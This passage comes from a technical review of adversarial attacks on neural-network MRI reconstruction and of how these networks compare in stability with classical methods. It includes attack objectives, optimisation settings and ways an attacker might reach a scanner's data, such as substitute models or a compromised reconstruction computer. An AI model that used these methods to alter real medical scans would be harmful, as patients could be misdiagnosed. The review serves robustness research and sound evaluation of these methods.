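Here $f$ is the network, $y = Ax$ are the clean measurements, and $p$ is either the correct image or the network's own clean output. The first term grows with the damage to the reconstruction, and the second penalizes large perturbations, so the weight $\lambda$ replaces a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. The search starts from a faint random image and follows the gradient, keeping part of the previous step's direction at each step.

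Antun, Renna and colleagues explained in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), an earlier version of the work, that this search has no built-in stopping point and that its settings affect which perturbation it finds. They therefore tried various settings and showed the results for their final choice. This is a sensible way to look for a worst case, but it doesn't estimate how often such a perturbation would arise on its own.

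A smaller error can be more dangerous than a larger one when it is harder to recognise. In an attack on Deep MRI, a cascade of convolutional networks trained on heart scans, 2,000 search steps produced a perturbation that was invisible in the image but caused artefacts that a reader could mistake for anatomy. After 6,000 steps, the output was so distorted that a clinician could reject it at once.

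AUTOMAP, which maps k-space straight to an image, failed differently. Both the harmful perturbations and the damage they caused looked like white noise. Antun and colleagues had drawn a small heart symbol on the brain scan, which faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew. Noise is common in MRI, so someone reading the scan would have little reason to distrust it.

| MRI network | Training scans | Share of k-space | Tiny perturbation | Added symbols | More samples than in training |
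|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain, one coil | 60% | noise-like damage | kept | cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | heart, one coil | 33% | severe artefacts | kept | better image |
| MRI-VN | knee, 15 coils | 15% | misleading artefacts | partly lost | no further gain |
| DAGAN | brain, one coil | 20% | not shown | heavily blurred | worse image |

The added symbols were playing-card suits and a line of text. The researchers chose them in advance and did not optimise them against any network, so this test shows how faithfully a network reconstructs unfamiliar details. Deep MRI kept every symbol, even when given a quarter of k-space instead of the third it was trained on, yet a tiny perturbation could severely distort its output. Across the six networks, Antun and colleagues observed that those most stable to either added details or tiny perturbations tended to be very unstable to the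 other. Checking only that small details survive therefore tells a developer little about how a network handles deliberate perturbations.

### What the tests of DAGAN establish

DAGAN's generator is a U-Net with eight layers in each half. It takes the aliased image produced by filling the skipped k-space positions with zeros and adds a correction to it. The training objective combines an adversarial loss with errors in the pixels, the spatial frequencies and the features of another network. The original weights were not public, so Antun and colleagues retrained the model following its developers' instructions.

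The added symbols came out badly blurred. In a separate test on 20 brain images, the researchers varied the share of k-space sampled from 1% to 50%, and image quality fell as the share rose above the 20% used in training. A likely explanation is that the generator had learned to remove the aliasing typical at 20% and kept correcting for it when there was less. This could happen in a hospital without an attacker, because some scanners let the operator change the sampling for each scan. An attacker with access to the scan settings could also degrade the image without adding a perturbation.

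Neither result involves a tiny perturbation, but Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) did attack DAGAN with one in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*. They added text and a faint optimised perturbation to two brain slices, and judged DAGAN's outputs the worst MRI reconstructions in the experiment. On images with brightness from 0 to 1, they displayed the perturbations on a scale from −0.05 to 0.05, so the changes were small but perhaps not negligible.

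This is direct but limited evidence that a GAN trained for MRI reconstruction can fail under attack. At 10% sampling, DAGAN had already lost inserted text in two other, unperturbed slices, so some of the damage in the attacked slices may be ordinary blurring. Wu and colleagues also ran the test to demonstrate their own method for stabilising such networks, and two slices are too few to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

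The experiments on DAGAN also don't show how the adversarial loss affects robustness, because they don't compare the same U-Net trained with and without a discriminator under attacks of the same budget. Evidence from outside MRI at least suggests that training with a discriminator does not prevent targeted attacks. In 2017, Kos and colleagues slightly perturbed the inputs of a model that combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder and made it output an image of a different class. Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, describe that work and distinguish it from their own, which looks for details that a network loses.

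### Features that the network loses

When a lesion disappears from an accelerated scan, either the scanner failed to record it or the network removed it. The network is at fault only if the scanner recorded the lesion, because otherwise no reconstruction method could recover it except by guessing from other changes in the tissue.

Undersampling is unlikely to remove a very small feature completely, because the Fourier transform spreads it across k-space. A single bright pixel contributes equally to every position, so a single-coil scan that keeps a quarter of the positions keeps a quarter of the pixel's energy, or half its Euclidean norm. Larger features concentrate more of their energy near the centre of k-space, which scans normally sample densely. A lesion is therefore seldom absent from the data, though its trace may be too weak to stand out from noise and aliasing.

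Cheng and colleagues (2020) used an attack to look for features of this kind. As Calivá and colleagues explain, the attacker adds a small synthetic feature to a knee scan and searches for one that the network fails to reproduce. The added feature is barely visible but represents something really in the patient, so the correct output includes it, unlike the perturbation in a usual attack. Cheng and colleagues tested a U-Net this way, then retrained it on the features it had lost.

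In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) regard that work as compelling evidence that networks often fail to retrieve information that the measurements contain. The same failure has happened without an attacker. According to Calivá and colleagues, some of the best networks at the 2019 fastMRI challenge missed a torn meniscus and small bony outgrowths. But a hospital cannot use a search for the synthetic features that are hardest to reconstruct to estimate what share of real lesions would disappear.

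A GAN's performance on this test is hard to predict. An adversarial loss favours sharp detail, which could help preserve a faint feature. But if few training scans contain such a feature, the discriminator may score healthy tissue in its place as realistic. DAGAN blurred the symbols, which is evidence against an adversarial loss helping, but this result covers only one model and shapes that do not occur in knees or brains.

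### Aiming at the injured ligament

An attack on the whole image may leave the important part of it almost untouched. Morshuis and colleagues therefore restricted the damage to regions in which a radiologist had marked an abnormality. They used knee scans from fastMRI and the bounding boxes in fastMRI+, a set of annotations for the same scans. Their attack solves

$$\max_{z}\ \|S \odot (f(\mathcal{M}(k+z)) - X)\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z_i\|_2 \le \eta\,\|k_i\|_2$$

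The vector $k_i$ holds the k-space data of coil $i$, and $z_i$ is the noise added to it. $\mathcal{M}$ removes the skipped samples, $X$ is the image from the complete scan, and $S$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The limit $\eta$, set relative to the size of each coil's data, went up to 2.5%. Ten steps of projected gradient descent were enough to cause visible damage.

Morshuis and colleagues attacked a U-Net and an E2E-VarNet at accelerations of 4 and 8. They trained their own versions because the training data for the public weights included the scans they planned to use to test the attack. To fit the available hardware, they cut E2E-VarNet from twelve repeated updates to eight and halved the channels in both networks. They expected the full-size models to behave similarly but did not check this.

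E2E-VarNet had the higher SSIM in the marked regions throughout, but as $\eta$ grew, both networks' scores fell at about the same rate. This surprised the researchers because E2E-VarNet enforces agreement with the measurements. However, the attack had altered those measurements.

A senior radiologist helped interpret examples at eightfold acceleration. In one knee, the complete scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. With 2% adversarial noise, the U-Net reconstruction showed a thickened ligament that could be mistaken for an acute injury, while the E2E-VarNet reconstruction suggested an old tear. In another knee, the ligament was ruptured, and the attacked E2E-VarNet reconstruction made it look more uniform, so a reader might miss the rupture. Attacking the entire image of that knee instead changed the ligament much less.

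The comparison helps to explain a disagreement with Genzel and colleagues, who found in 2020 that attacks left diagnostically relevant regions largely unaffected. Those attacks targeted the whole image, and a ligament occupies too few pixels to contribute much to the total error. However, Morshuis and colleagues present the misleading knee images as individual examples and do not report how often adversarial noise changed a diagnosis.

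Their other attack simulates a patient lying at a slightly different angle, without adding noise. It reconstructs the image, then rotates it back for comparison. The search tried every angle from −5° to 5° in steps of 0.1° and kept the one that gave the worst reconstruction. Rotation did less damage than noise, but in one knee a turn of −4.9° made the U-Net's image of the ligament fuzzy enough to suggest a tear where there was only a mild sprain. The damage changed smoothly with the angle, and a range of neighbouring angles gave poor results.

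Some of this may be due to the sampling pattern rather than the network. Rotating the knee also rotates its k-space, but the sampling pattern stays fixed, so the scanner records different spatial frequencies of the ligament at each angle. The worst angle may be one at which the pattern misses more of the useful data. Rotating a complete scan had almost no visible effect, but this control can't rule out the sampling explanation because a complete scan has no missing data.

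### Inserting a chosen detail

Morshuis and colleagues chose where the damage should fall and left its form to the optimiser. Buğday and colleagues, in February 2026, also chose what should appear. They took the network's clean reconstruction, drew a short white line in its centre and looked for a k-space perturbation that would make the network draw that line itself. With $z$ now denoting the k-space data, the attack minimises

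$$\frac{\|m \odot (F(z+\delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. $F$ is the reconstruction network and $y_t$ is the clean output with the line drawn on it. The mask $m$ is 1 on the line and 0 everywhere else. The first fraction is the mean squared error along the line, and the second is the mean squared change in the rest of the image. A perfect attack would bring both to zero.

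Each fraction is an average over its own region, so the pixels do not count equally. If the line covers 60 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, an error in one of them counts as much as the same error in about 1,100 background pixels. The optimiser can therefore improve the line even when doing so causes considerable distortion elsewhere.

The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget and takes 150 steps. Each step moves every perturbed value by 0.0000001 in the direction that lowers the objective, clips the total change at 0.000001, and keeps the best perturbation so far. K-space values are complex numbers, but Buğday and colleagues perturbed only the real parts, which they found sufficient. The attack needs the network's weights and the patient's undersampled data, but not a complete reference scan, which Morshuis and colleagues used.

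Buğday and colleagues attacked pre-trained U-Nets for single-coil knees, multi-coil knees and multi-coil brains, and pre-trained E2E-VarNets for the two multi-coil sets. None of these networks was trained as a GAN. To measure the change in the input, they filled the skipped positions with zeros, applied the inverse Fourier transform and compared the clean and attacked images. They then compared the network's reconstructions of both in the same way. In the table, the value before each arrow is for the inputs and the value after it is for the reconstructions. Both are averaged over all scans.

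| Network and scans | PSNR (dB) | NRMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 → 34.24 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 → 28.48 | 0.02 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 → 26.00 | 0.01 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 → 31.70 | 0.02 → 0.42 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 → 41.72 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

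The input NRMSE of 0.01 to 0.02 means that the attack changed the zero-filled image by roughly 1% to 2%, which is within the range that Morshuis and colleagues explored. Because fastMRI's k-space values are tiny, the limit of one millionth only sounds far stricter than theirs.

In every row, the networks amplified the perturbations, making the relative change roughly ten or more times larger after reconstruction. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between scans. For the U-Net on brains, the NRMSE had a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.07, so some reconstructions must have degraded severely while others changed much less. On multi-coil knees, which network did worse depends on the metric, since the U-Net had the worse PSNR and E2E-VarNet had the worse NRMSE.

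Much of the damage was outside the line. In the sample images, the knee joint changed shape and brains gained what looked like extra grooves. Buğday and colleagues considered these distortions biologically plausible and thought they could mislead an expert. They also thought the brain images looked less severely affected than the knee images, although the U-Net's average scores were worst on brains.

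#### The comparison with total variation

Buğday and colleagues then asked whether a hospital could detect the attack by reconstructing each scan a second time with total variation, a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes in brightness. If an attack misleads only the network, the two reconstructions should differ more for attacked scans than for clean ones.

They computed PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM between the two reconstructions for clean and attacked scans. The clean and attacked distributions overlapped almost completely. The only visible exception, an unusual peak in SSIM for the U-Net on brains, did not recur on other data. The optimisation did not use the total-variation method, so an attacker would not have to plan for this check.

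The detector probably failed because a network and a total-variation method produce rather different images of any scan, which makes the extra difference from an attack hard to distinguish. A different detector that compares small patches might pick up a new line that whole-image averages miss.

#### Did the line appear?

The scores in the table cannot answer this. Suppose that the attack works perfectly and adds a 60-pixel line to a 256 × 256 image, half the brightness range above the tissue beneath it, with no other change. The PSNR between the clean and attacked reconstructions is then

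$$10\log_{10}\frac{65{,}536}{60 \times 0.5^2} \approx 36.4\ \text{dB}$$

Several averages in the table are well below this, which suggests widespread distortion. E2E-VarNet's 41.72 dB on brains is higher and could mean a fainter line or no line.

Buğday and colleagues rely instead on the final value of the objective, which was almost always around $10^{-8}$ or less. They read this as a sign of success. On images with brightness from 0 to 1 it would be one, but the images here appear to have a much smaller range. In the single-coil case, a k-space change of at most 0.000001 per value gives a root mean squared image error of at most 0.000001, provided that the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve the Euclidean norm. With the reported PSNR of 55.60 dB, the peak brightness $L$ of a typical image is then at most

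$$L \approx 10^{-6} \times 10^{55.60/20} \approx 0.0006$$

If an attack has no effect, the background term is zero and the line term is the squared difference between the white line and the tissue beneath it. If that difference is 0.0001, a sixth of the peak, the objective is $10^{-8}$. An attack that fails completely can therefore produce a value of that order. Much lower values could show success, but only when compared with the objective's value at the start of the attack, which the paper does not give.

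The table supports this estimate of the units. The background term nearly equals the mean squared error of the whole image. If it is $10^{-8}$ and the PSNR is 34.24 dB, as for single-coil knees, the peak brightness is about 0.005, far below 1, and it is lower still if the objective is smaller.

A separate problem is that the pseudocode adds the perturbation to the real part of k-space at each step and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The real parts of k-space values are often negative, unlike the pixels of photographs, for which this clipping is normal. A value of −0.0001 would become 0, a change 100 times larger than the stated budget. Clipping all the negative values would alter the input drastically, which is inconsistent with input scores above 50 dB.

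Either the experiments did not clip in this way, or the attack optimised clipped inputs and the table reports results for unclipped ones. In the second case, the perturbations were tuned to data that the networks never received in the final comparison. The line that builds the perturbed input in the study's public code would show which happened.

These limitations weaken the claim that the attack reliably inserts a detail of the attacker's choice, but not the finding that small input changes produced much larger output changes. The sample images are better evidence for that claim, but the researchers marked the suspicious areas themselves, and the paper reports no ratings by radiologists. A short white line in the middle of a brain also looks very different from a realistic tumour or meniscal tear. Buğday and colleagues suggest using real abnormalities from annotated scans as targets, which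 would be a much more relevant test.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are harder to target with gradient-based attacks than U-Nets or GAN generators. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step. The output also varies between runs, so a perturbation fitted to one run may have less effect on the next.

An attacker can avoid both problems by computing the perturbation on a simpler network and applying it to the diffusion model. Han, Nebelung and Khader (2024) studied such transferred perturbations and concluded that leading diffusion-based reconstruction methods are vulnerable to them. With larger perturbations, the diffusion models produced artefacts resembling Gaussian noise, which were harder to detect than the artefacts of networks trained on pairs of measurements and images. AUTOMAP's noise-like failures were also hard for a reader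 to detect.

An attacker without a manufacturer's weights may be able to train a substitute model on public scans such as fastMRI. Perturbations made on the substitute are more likely to work if the two models have similar weaknesses, but Antun and colleagues found that different networks could require quite different perturbations. The success of U-Net perturbations against diffusion models therefore does not show that they would also work against a GAN. An attacker who has the GAN's weights can compute perturbations on it directly, without a substitute.

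### From simulation to a working scanner

The researchers in these experiments worked on stored data. They had the whole scan before the attack began, could run the network as often as they liked, and computed a separate perturbation for each scan. Morshuis and colleagues also knew where the injury was and what the complete scan looked like. A real accelerated examination doesn't produce a complete scan, but an attacker could use the network's clean output in its place in the formula, as Buğday and colleagues do.

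How a perturbation enters the data also determines who could carry out the attack. Antun and colleagues change the image and pass the change through the forward model, so the measurements stay consistent with some possible object in the scanner. Morshuis and colleagues let the noise in each coil vary independently. Software on the reconstruction computer could add such noise, but a radio transmitter in the room could not easily do so, because its signal would reach all the coils at once in proportions the attacker does not control. The simulations therefore describe a compromised computer better than outside interference.

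Commercial reconstruction software may also filter, rescale or combine the coil data before the network receives them. A perturbation computed without those steps might lose its effect, but an attacker who knew them could include them in the gradient calculation. Experiments on fastMRI with public network designs cannot show whether a perturbation would work on a particular manufacturer's machine.

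Several of the researchers are more concerned about accidental noise than about attackers. Morshuis and colleagues measured the thermal noise in their scans and found it similar in size to their adversarial noise, so they consider it plausible that such noise could occur in practice. Buğday and colleagues likewise conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. But random noise normally does far less damage than adversarial noise of the same size, and Buğday and colleagues report no test comparing the two.

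Antun and colleagues argue more carefully that harmful perturbations could occur by chance. They took the smallest harmful perturbation for Deep MRI, added random noise a quarter as large, and found that the artefact remained. This suggests that harmful perturbations fill a small ball around the one that the search found, so the probability of hitting one by chance is not zero. It can still be tiny. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the chance that a random direction points into a ball of that relative size is less than $4^{-65{,}536}$, which is less than $10^{-39{,}000}$. There may be many such balls, which would raise the overall probability, and Antun and colleagues note that patient movement, unusual anatomy and faulty equipment cause changes that are far from random. Their experiment does not give the probability of a harmful perturbation in any of these cases.

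A successful white-box attack proves much more than a failed one, because it shows that a particular network produces badly wrong output for some inputs close to an ordinary scan. Calivá and colleagues value attacks mainly as a way to find these rare cases, which average scores miss.

The rotation attack is the easiest to reproduce on a real scanner. Its search takes about a hundred runs of the network, without access to gradients or weights, and patients often lie rotated by a few degrees. A hospital could scan a phantom, an artificial object with known contents, at a series of angles and check whether its small details remain visible in each reconstruction. Scanning it repeatedly at a single angle would show how much of the variation comes from ordinary noise.

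## Whether neural networks are less stable than classical reconstruction

Most of the attacks described so far targeted neural networks, so they cannot show whether classical methods are more stable. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that they are, because any method that accurately recovers a barely measured detail must react strongly to small changes in the measurements.

### A limit on every method

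Let $\Psi$ be any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network. Take two images $x$ and $x'$, such as the same brain without and with a lesion, and suppose that $\Psi$ recovers each from noise-free measurements to within an error of $\eta$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|x-x'\| \le \|x-\Psi(Ax)\| + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| + \|\Psi(Ax')-x'\|$$

$$\|x-x'\| \le 2\eta + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|$$

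$$\frac{\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|}{\|A(x-x')\|} \ge \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\|A(x-x')\|}$$

The left-hand side of the last line is the amplification ratio for one particular perturbation, $A(x'-x)$, which is the lesion's own contribution to k-space. Suppose that the lesion has norm 1 and changes the measurements by only 0.01, and that $\eta = 0.1$. The ratio is then at least

$$\frac{1 - 2 \times 0.1}{0.01} = 80$$

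This perturbation makes the healthy patient's data identical to those the lesion would have produced, so a reconstruction showing the lesion is correct for those data. The error arises because the scan took too few measurements.

A method can avoid the high ratio only by being less accurate. If it amplifies changes at most tenfold, the same inequality requires $\eta \ge 0.45$, so it might show a half-strength lesion in both patients.

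Users of classical methods also make this choice when they set the regularisation weight. Tikhonov regularisation, one of the simplest methods, minimises $\|Ax-y\|^2 + \mu\|x\|^2$. Along a direction that $A$ shrinks by a factor of $\sigma$, it multiplies the measured signal by $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\mu)$. If the lesion lies along a direction with $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\mu$ is zero, this factor is 100, which restores the lesion to full strength but also magnifies any error in that direction a hundredfold. With $\mu = 0.01$ the factor is about 1, and only 1% of the lesion's contrast survives.

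Whether the bound matters depends on the lesion and the sampling pattern. A single bright pixel in a single-coil scan that keeps a random quarter of k-space retains half its norm, so the bound is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. The lesion in the example retains only a hundredth of its norm. The bound is large for differences that the sampling pattern nearly misses, such as fine stripes at a skipped frequency. A low bound does not prove that a method is stable, because a badly trained network can be much more sensitive than the bound requires.

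### Hallucination and the accuracy-stability trade-off

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025) develops a theory around this bound, which holds for any continuous method. The kernel in the title is the null space of $A$. The paper states the bound with $\eta$ in the denominator instead of the measured difference, which gives only 8 in the example above, but its proof also yields the sharper 80. The paper also shows that a method is unstable if it recovers one image well but returns something very different for a second image with nearly the same measurements.

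#### A stable method can also hallucinate

Suppose that $\Psi$ amplifies changes in the measurements at most $L$-fold and recovers an image containing a lesion to within $\delta$, and that the lesion changes the measurements by at most $\delta$. Gottschling and colleagues prove that $\Psi$ then also reconstructs the lesion in an otherwise identical healthy patient, to within $(1+2L)\delta$, even with measurement noise of size up to $\delta$. With $L = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this error is at most 0.11, too small to hide a lesion of norm 1. Because the method barely reacts to small changes in the measurements, it cannot distinguish the two patients.

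They demonstrated this with a network trained to recover, from 20% of k-space, a brain image containing two artificial details. One detail, a Mickey Mouse figure, lay in the null space, while the other, a thumb, clearly affected the measurements. Given measurements of the brain without either detail, the network produced an image that contained the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

This result covers every method with bounded amplification. A companion result, for networks only, is that any family of networks with a linear final layer contains one that hallucinates in this way. The network in the proof ignores its input and always returns the same image, so the proof does not show that training tends to produce such networks.

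#### Good test scores are not enough

Gottschling and colleagues consider any method with bounded amplification and a low error on some finite set of images, which may include the test set. They prove that this set can be extended in infinitely many ways so that the method hallucinates on every added image. The added images are variations on a single original with a detail that the scan barely measures. Real brain images may not resemble such a collection, but by this theorem, a low test error alone cannot guarantee that a method won't hallucinate.

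For the same collections, they describe an algorithm that builds a separate network for each set of measurements and avoids the errors. This part is specific to networks, and the algorithm needs to know the collection in advance.

Another theorem shows why fitting the training data closely can be a poor strategy. Suppose the training set contains a healthy image but not a second image that differs only by a lesion of norm 0.5 that the measurements don't capture. A method that reproduces the healthy image perfectly has an error of 0.5 on the second image, whereas a method that returned the midpoint of the two would have an error of only 0.25 on either.

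#### How likely the failures are

Gottschling and colleagues also conclude that instabilities and hallucinations "are not rare events", but their theorem supports a weaker claim. If noise can take any value, the probability of failure is above zero, but it may be tiny. They can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 by centring Gaussian noise on a harmful perturbation and making its spread small enough, but there is no reason to expect ordinary scanner noise to be centred there. The theorem is more useful to an attacker, because it implies that a harmful perturbation still works after a little random noise is added.

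Their experiments provide more direct evidence. Zero-mean Gaussian noise made Deep MRI, one of the networks that Antun and colleagues had attacked, remove a feature from the image. This example does not show how often that happens.

#### When classical methods escape

Compressed sensing can avoid these problems if $A$ has the robust null space property. Under this condition, two images that can each be described by a few wavelet coefficients must be similar if their measurements are nearly the same, so no two such images can form the pair $x$ and $x'$. The guarantee depends on the sampling pattern and on how well a few wavelet coefficients describe the patient's image, and it is weak for details they describe poorly.

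Forcing the output to agree with the measurements does not remove the trade-off, because the healthy image and the image with the lesion both agree with the measurements almost perfectly. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that training on several sampling patterns does not remove it either. They think that regularisation and adversarial training, in which they include GANs, may counter some of the mechanisms but introduce a new sensitivity to the regularisation weight.

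#### Whether training can find a stable network

A stable and accurate network may exist even when no algorithm can compute it. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) constructs well-conditioned problems where this happens. For a chosen number of digits $K$, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute a network correct to $K$ digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits only with arbitrarily many training examples, but it can reach $K-2$ digits with a limited number. The constructed problems need not resemble MRI.

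Colbrook and colleagues also gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks for inverse problems, and built some by unrolling a classical optimisation method. Networks may also be more robust when the data are noisy. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) accepts that networks often cannot be highly accurate under even slight noise, but argues that when the noise is strong, their solutions can be very robust relative to it. This is consistent with the trade-off, since nobody expects such high accuracy from noisy data.

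### Experiments that attacked both kinds of method

A fair comparison needs a separate attack on each method. Antun and colleagues optimised their perturbations only against networks, so the perturbations' mild effect on compressed sensing does not show that compressed sensing is safe.

#### Networks against total variation

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total variation. They unrolled total variation's optimisation algorithm into differentiable steps so that they could attack it by gradient descent. For every method, they looked for the measurement perturbation of a given size that caused the largest error, and kept the worst result from several random starts.

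The MRI experiment used knee images from fastMRI, with simulated single-coil measurements along 50 radial lines, or about 17% of k-space. The table gives the mean error over 30 images, relative to the size of each true image. The column headings give the size of the perturbation relative to the measurements.

| Method | No perturbation | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 9.35% | 10.34% | 12.96% |
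| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.41% | 8.67% | 9.84% |
| Tiramisu with learned inversion | 7.98% | 8.26% | 8.60% | 10.19% |
| Iterative network | 7.08% | 7.35% | 7.67% | 9.20% |

Tiramisu is a U-Net with denser connections. The iterative network alternates U-Nets with data-consistency steps, much like E2E-VarNet. At the largest perturbation, total variation's error rose by 4.6 percentage points and the U-Net's by only 1.7. Total variation blurred fine detail, while the networks' images stayed sharp. Tiramisu was more accurate than the U-Net on clean data and less accurate at the 2.5% perturbation. This fits the trade-off, although the difference is small compared with the variation between images.

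The results were closer on simulated images of ellipses with gentle brightness gradients, which suit total variation much better than knee scans do. With no noise, total variation had an error of 0.4%, against 1.5% for the iterative network and 2.9% for the U-Net. Adversarial noise of 8% raised all three errors to between 19% and 21%. Random noise of the same size gave errors of 5.5% for total variation, 2.5% for the iterative network and 3.7% for the U-Net. Adversarial noise therefore added between 15 and 17 percentage points more error than random noise for each method, so a gap between the two does not by itself show that a network is defective.

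The attacked iterative network produced an image with false ellipses. Genzel and colleagues then applied total variation reconstruction to the same perturbed measurements, and the ellipses appeared again. The attack had in effect added real ellipses to the data, just as the perturbation $A(x'-x)$ adds a lesion. Perturbations made for total variation did not transfer to the networks.

They also attached a digit classifier to each reconstruction method and attacked the two stages together. Above a certain perturbation size, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero with every method, including total variation, although a person could still recognise the digit in the example images. An attack can therefore make an automated diagnosis wrong even when the reconstruction method is stable.

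#### Four methods on multi-coil knees

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) attacked a U-Net, E2E-VarNet, wavelet-based compressed sensing and ConvDecoder, an untrained network that starts from random weights and fits them to each patient's measurements. It used ten knee images at fourfold acceleration and applied each perturbation to all four methods.

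Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations made for it. A perturbation made for the U-Net had little effect on compressed sensing, and one made for compressed sensing had little effect on the U-Net. This explains how Antun and colleagues could find compressed sensing so stable.

ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and compressed sensing, and E2E-VarNet appeared slightly less robust than both. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods because the search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. They also used projected gradient descent to search for perturbations to the trained networks, but a new optimisation method for the rest.

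Classical reconstruction had no advantage in other tests. On knee scans from a different source, all the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy. Compressed sensing lost accuracy because its settings had been tuned to the original scans. It was also worse than the trained networks at recovering small real abnormalities.

#### Parallel imaging

In *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) attacked CG-SENSE and GRAPPA, two methods that hospitals used long before neural networks. Neither method learns from other patients. CG-SENSE finds the image that best fits the data from all the coils, given a map of each coil's sensitivity. GRAPPA fills in skipped k-space samples from their neighbours, using weights estimated from the fully sampled centre.

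The researchers computed a perturbation with a single FGSM step, using the gradient through ten iterations of CG-SENSE, on 15-coil knee data at fourfold acceleration. The perturbation changed no pixel of the zero-filled image by more than 1/255 of the brightest value. CG-SENSE failed visibly, and so did GRAPPA and multi-coil compressed sensing when given perturbations derived from the same attack. The evidence is example images without average scores, so it shows that these methods can fail but not how often.

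Zhang and colleagues then attacked an unrolled network and examined its parts. The perturbation had little effect after a single pass through the neural regulariser, but visibly degraded the image after a single data-consistency step. That step contains no neural network and solves much the same linear problem as CG-SENSE. At least in this network, most of the instability came from the part it shares with classical reconstruction.

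### Why the results differ

All three studies found that classical methods are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. They reached different conclusions about how severe the damage is and whether neural networks are affected more, and they used different experiments.

| | Genzel and colleagues | Darestani and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI data | simulated, one coil | 15 coils | 15 coils |
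| Sampling | radial lines, 17% | parallel lines, fourfold acceleration | parallel lines, fourfold acceleration |
| Perturbed data | k-space | k-space | zero-filled image |
| Classical method | total variation | wavelet compressed sensing | CG-SENSE, GRAPPA, wavelet compressed sensing |

#### Coils and the place of the perturbation

With one coil and a suitably scaled Fourier transform, $A$ either keeps each spatial frequency at full strength or drops it, so filling the gaps with zeros never magnifies an error. With many coils, inverting $A$ magnifies errors along the weakly measured directions. Gottschling and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the instability of compressed sensing in the experiments by Darestani and colleagues.

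Perturbing the zero-filled image makes an attack on a multi-coil method look smaller than it is. If $A$ shrinks changes along some direction to a tenth of their size, an attacker has to change k-space by 10 to change the zero-filled image by 1 along that direction, and unregularised least squares then changes the output by 100. The output change is 100 times the change in the zero-filled image but only 10 times the change in k-space. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the image because it is hard to set a single limit on the change to each value in k-space, but their perturbation budget is not comparable with the other two.

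#### Sampling pattern

Genzel and colleagues repeated their knee experiment with the parallel-line sampling pattern of the original fastMRI challenge. Although the scan kept about 23% of k-space instead of 17%, total variation and a Tiramisu network both became more vulnerable and produced line-shaped artefacts. Skipping whole lines leaves features in one orientation poorly measured, so a small change in the data can create or remove them. A radial pattern spreads its gaps more evenly. The favourable results on radial data may therefore overstate how stable networks are for scans that skip parallel lines.

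#### Noise in training

Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training, and they suspect that the networks attacked by Antun and colleagues were trained on noise-free data. To test whether this matters, they trained an iterative network on handwritten digits with and without noise. The error of the network trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. Gottschling and colleagues repeated the comparison with three networks and found that the one trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable. Training noise probably explains part of the disagreement, but the researchers attacked different networks on different data, so nobody can tell how much.

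#### Noise level and tuning

The ranking of the methods by error can depend on the size of the perturbation. On the ellipses, total variation had the lowest error at 0.5% adversarial noise, at 2.5%, compared with 2.8% for the iterative network and 4.3% for the U-Net. At 8% noise, the iterative network had the lowest error.

Tuning matters for the same reason as in the Tikhonov example. For the ellipses, Genzel and colleagues searched for the best total-variation weight over a range of noise levels, using the test images themselves. A hospital could not do this because it would not know the size of an attack in advance. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for clean and attacked scans. A stronger regulariser might have reduced the damage, but it would also have blurred ordinary images.

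### Where the comparison stands

These experiments do not support the claim that neural networks are inherently less stable than classical methods. They show that some networks are unstable, and that networks trained with noise can withstand attacks at least as well as total variation on single-coil data. For multi-coil scans, which hospitals normally use, every method the researchers attacked was vulnerable, and no reliable ranking exists.

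In their 2024 review, Heckel and colleagues still list instability as a significant hurdle for deep learning in MRI. They caution that comparisons between reconstruction algorithms depend on the set-up and the metric, and call for new and more diverse benchmarks. The 2026 attack by Buğday and colleagues does not change this assessment, because they targeted only networks and used total variation only as a check.

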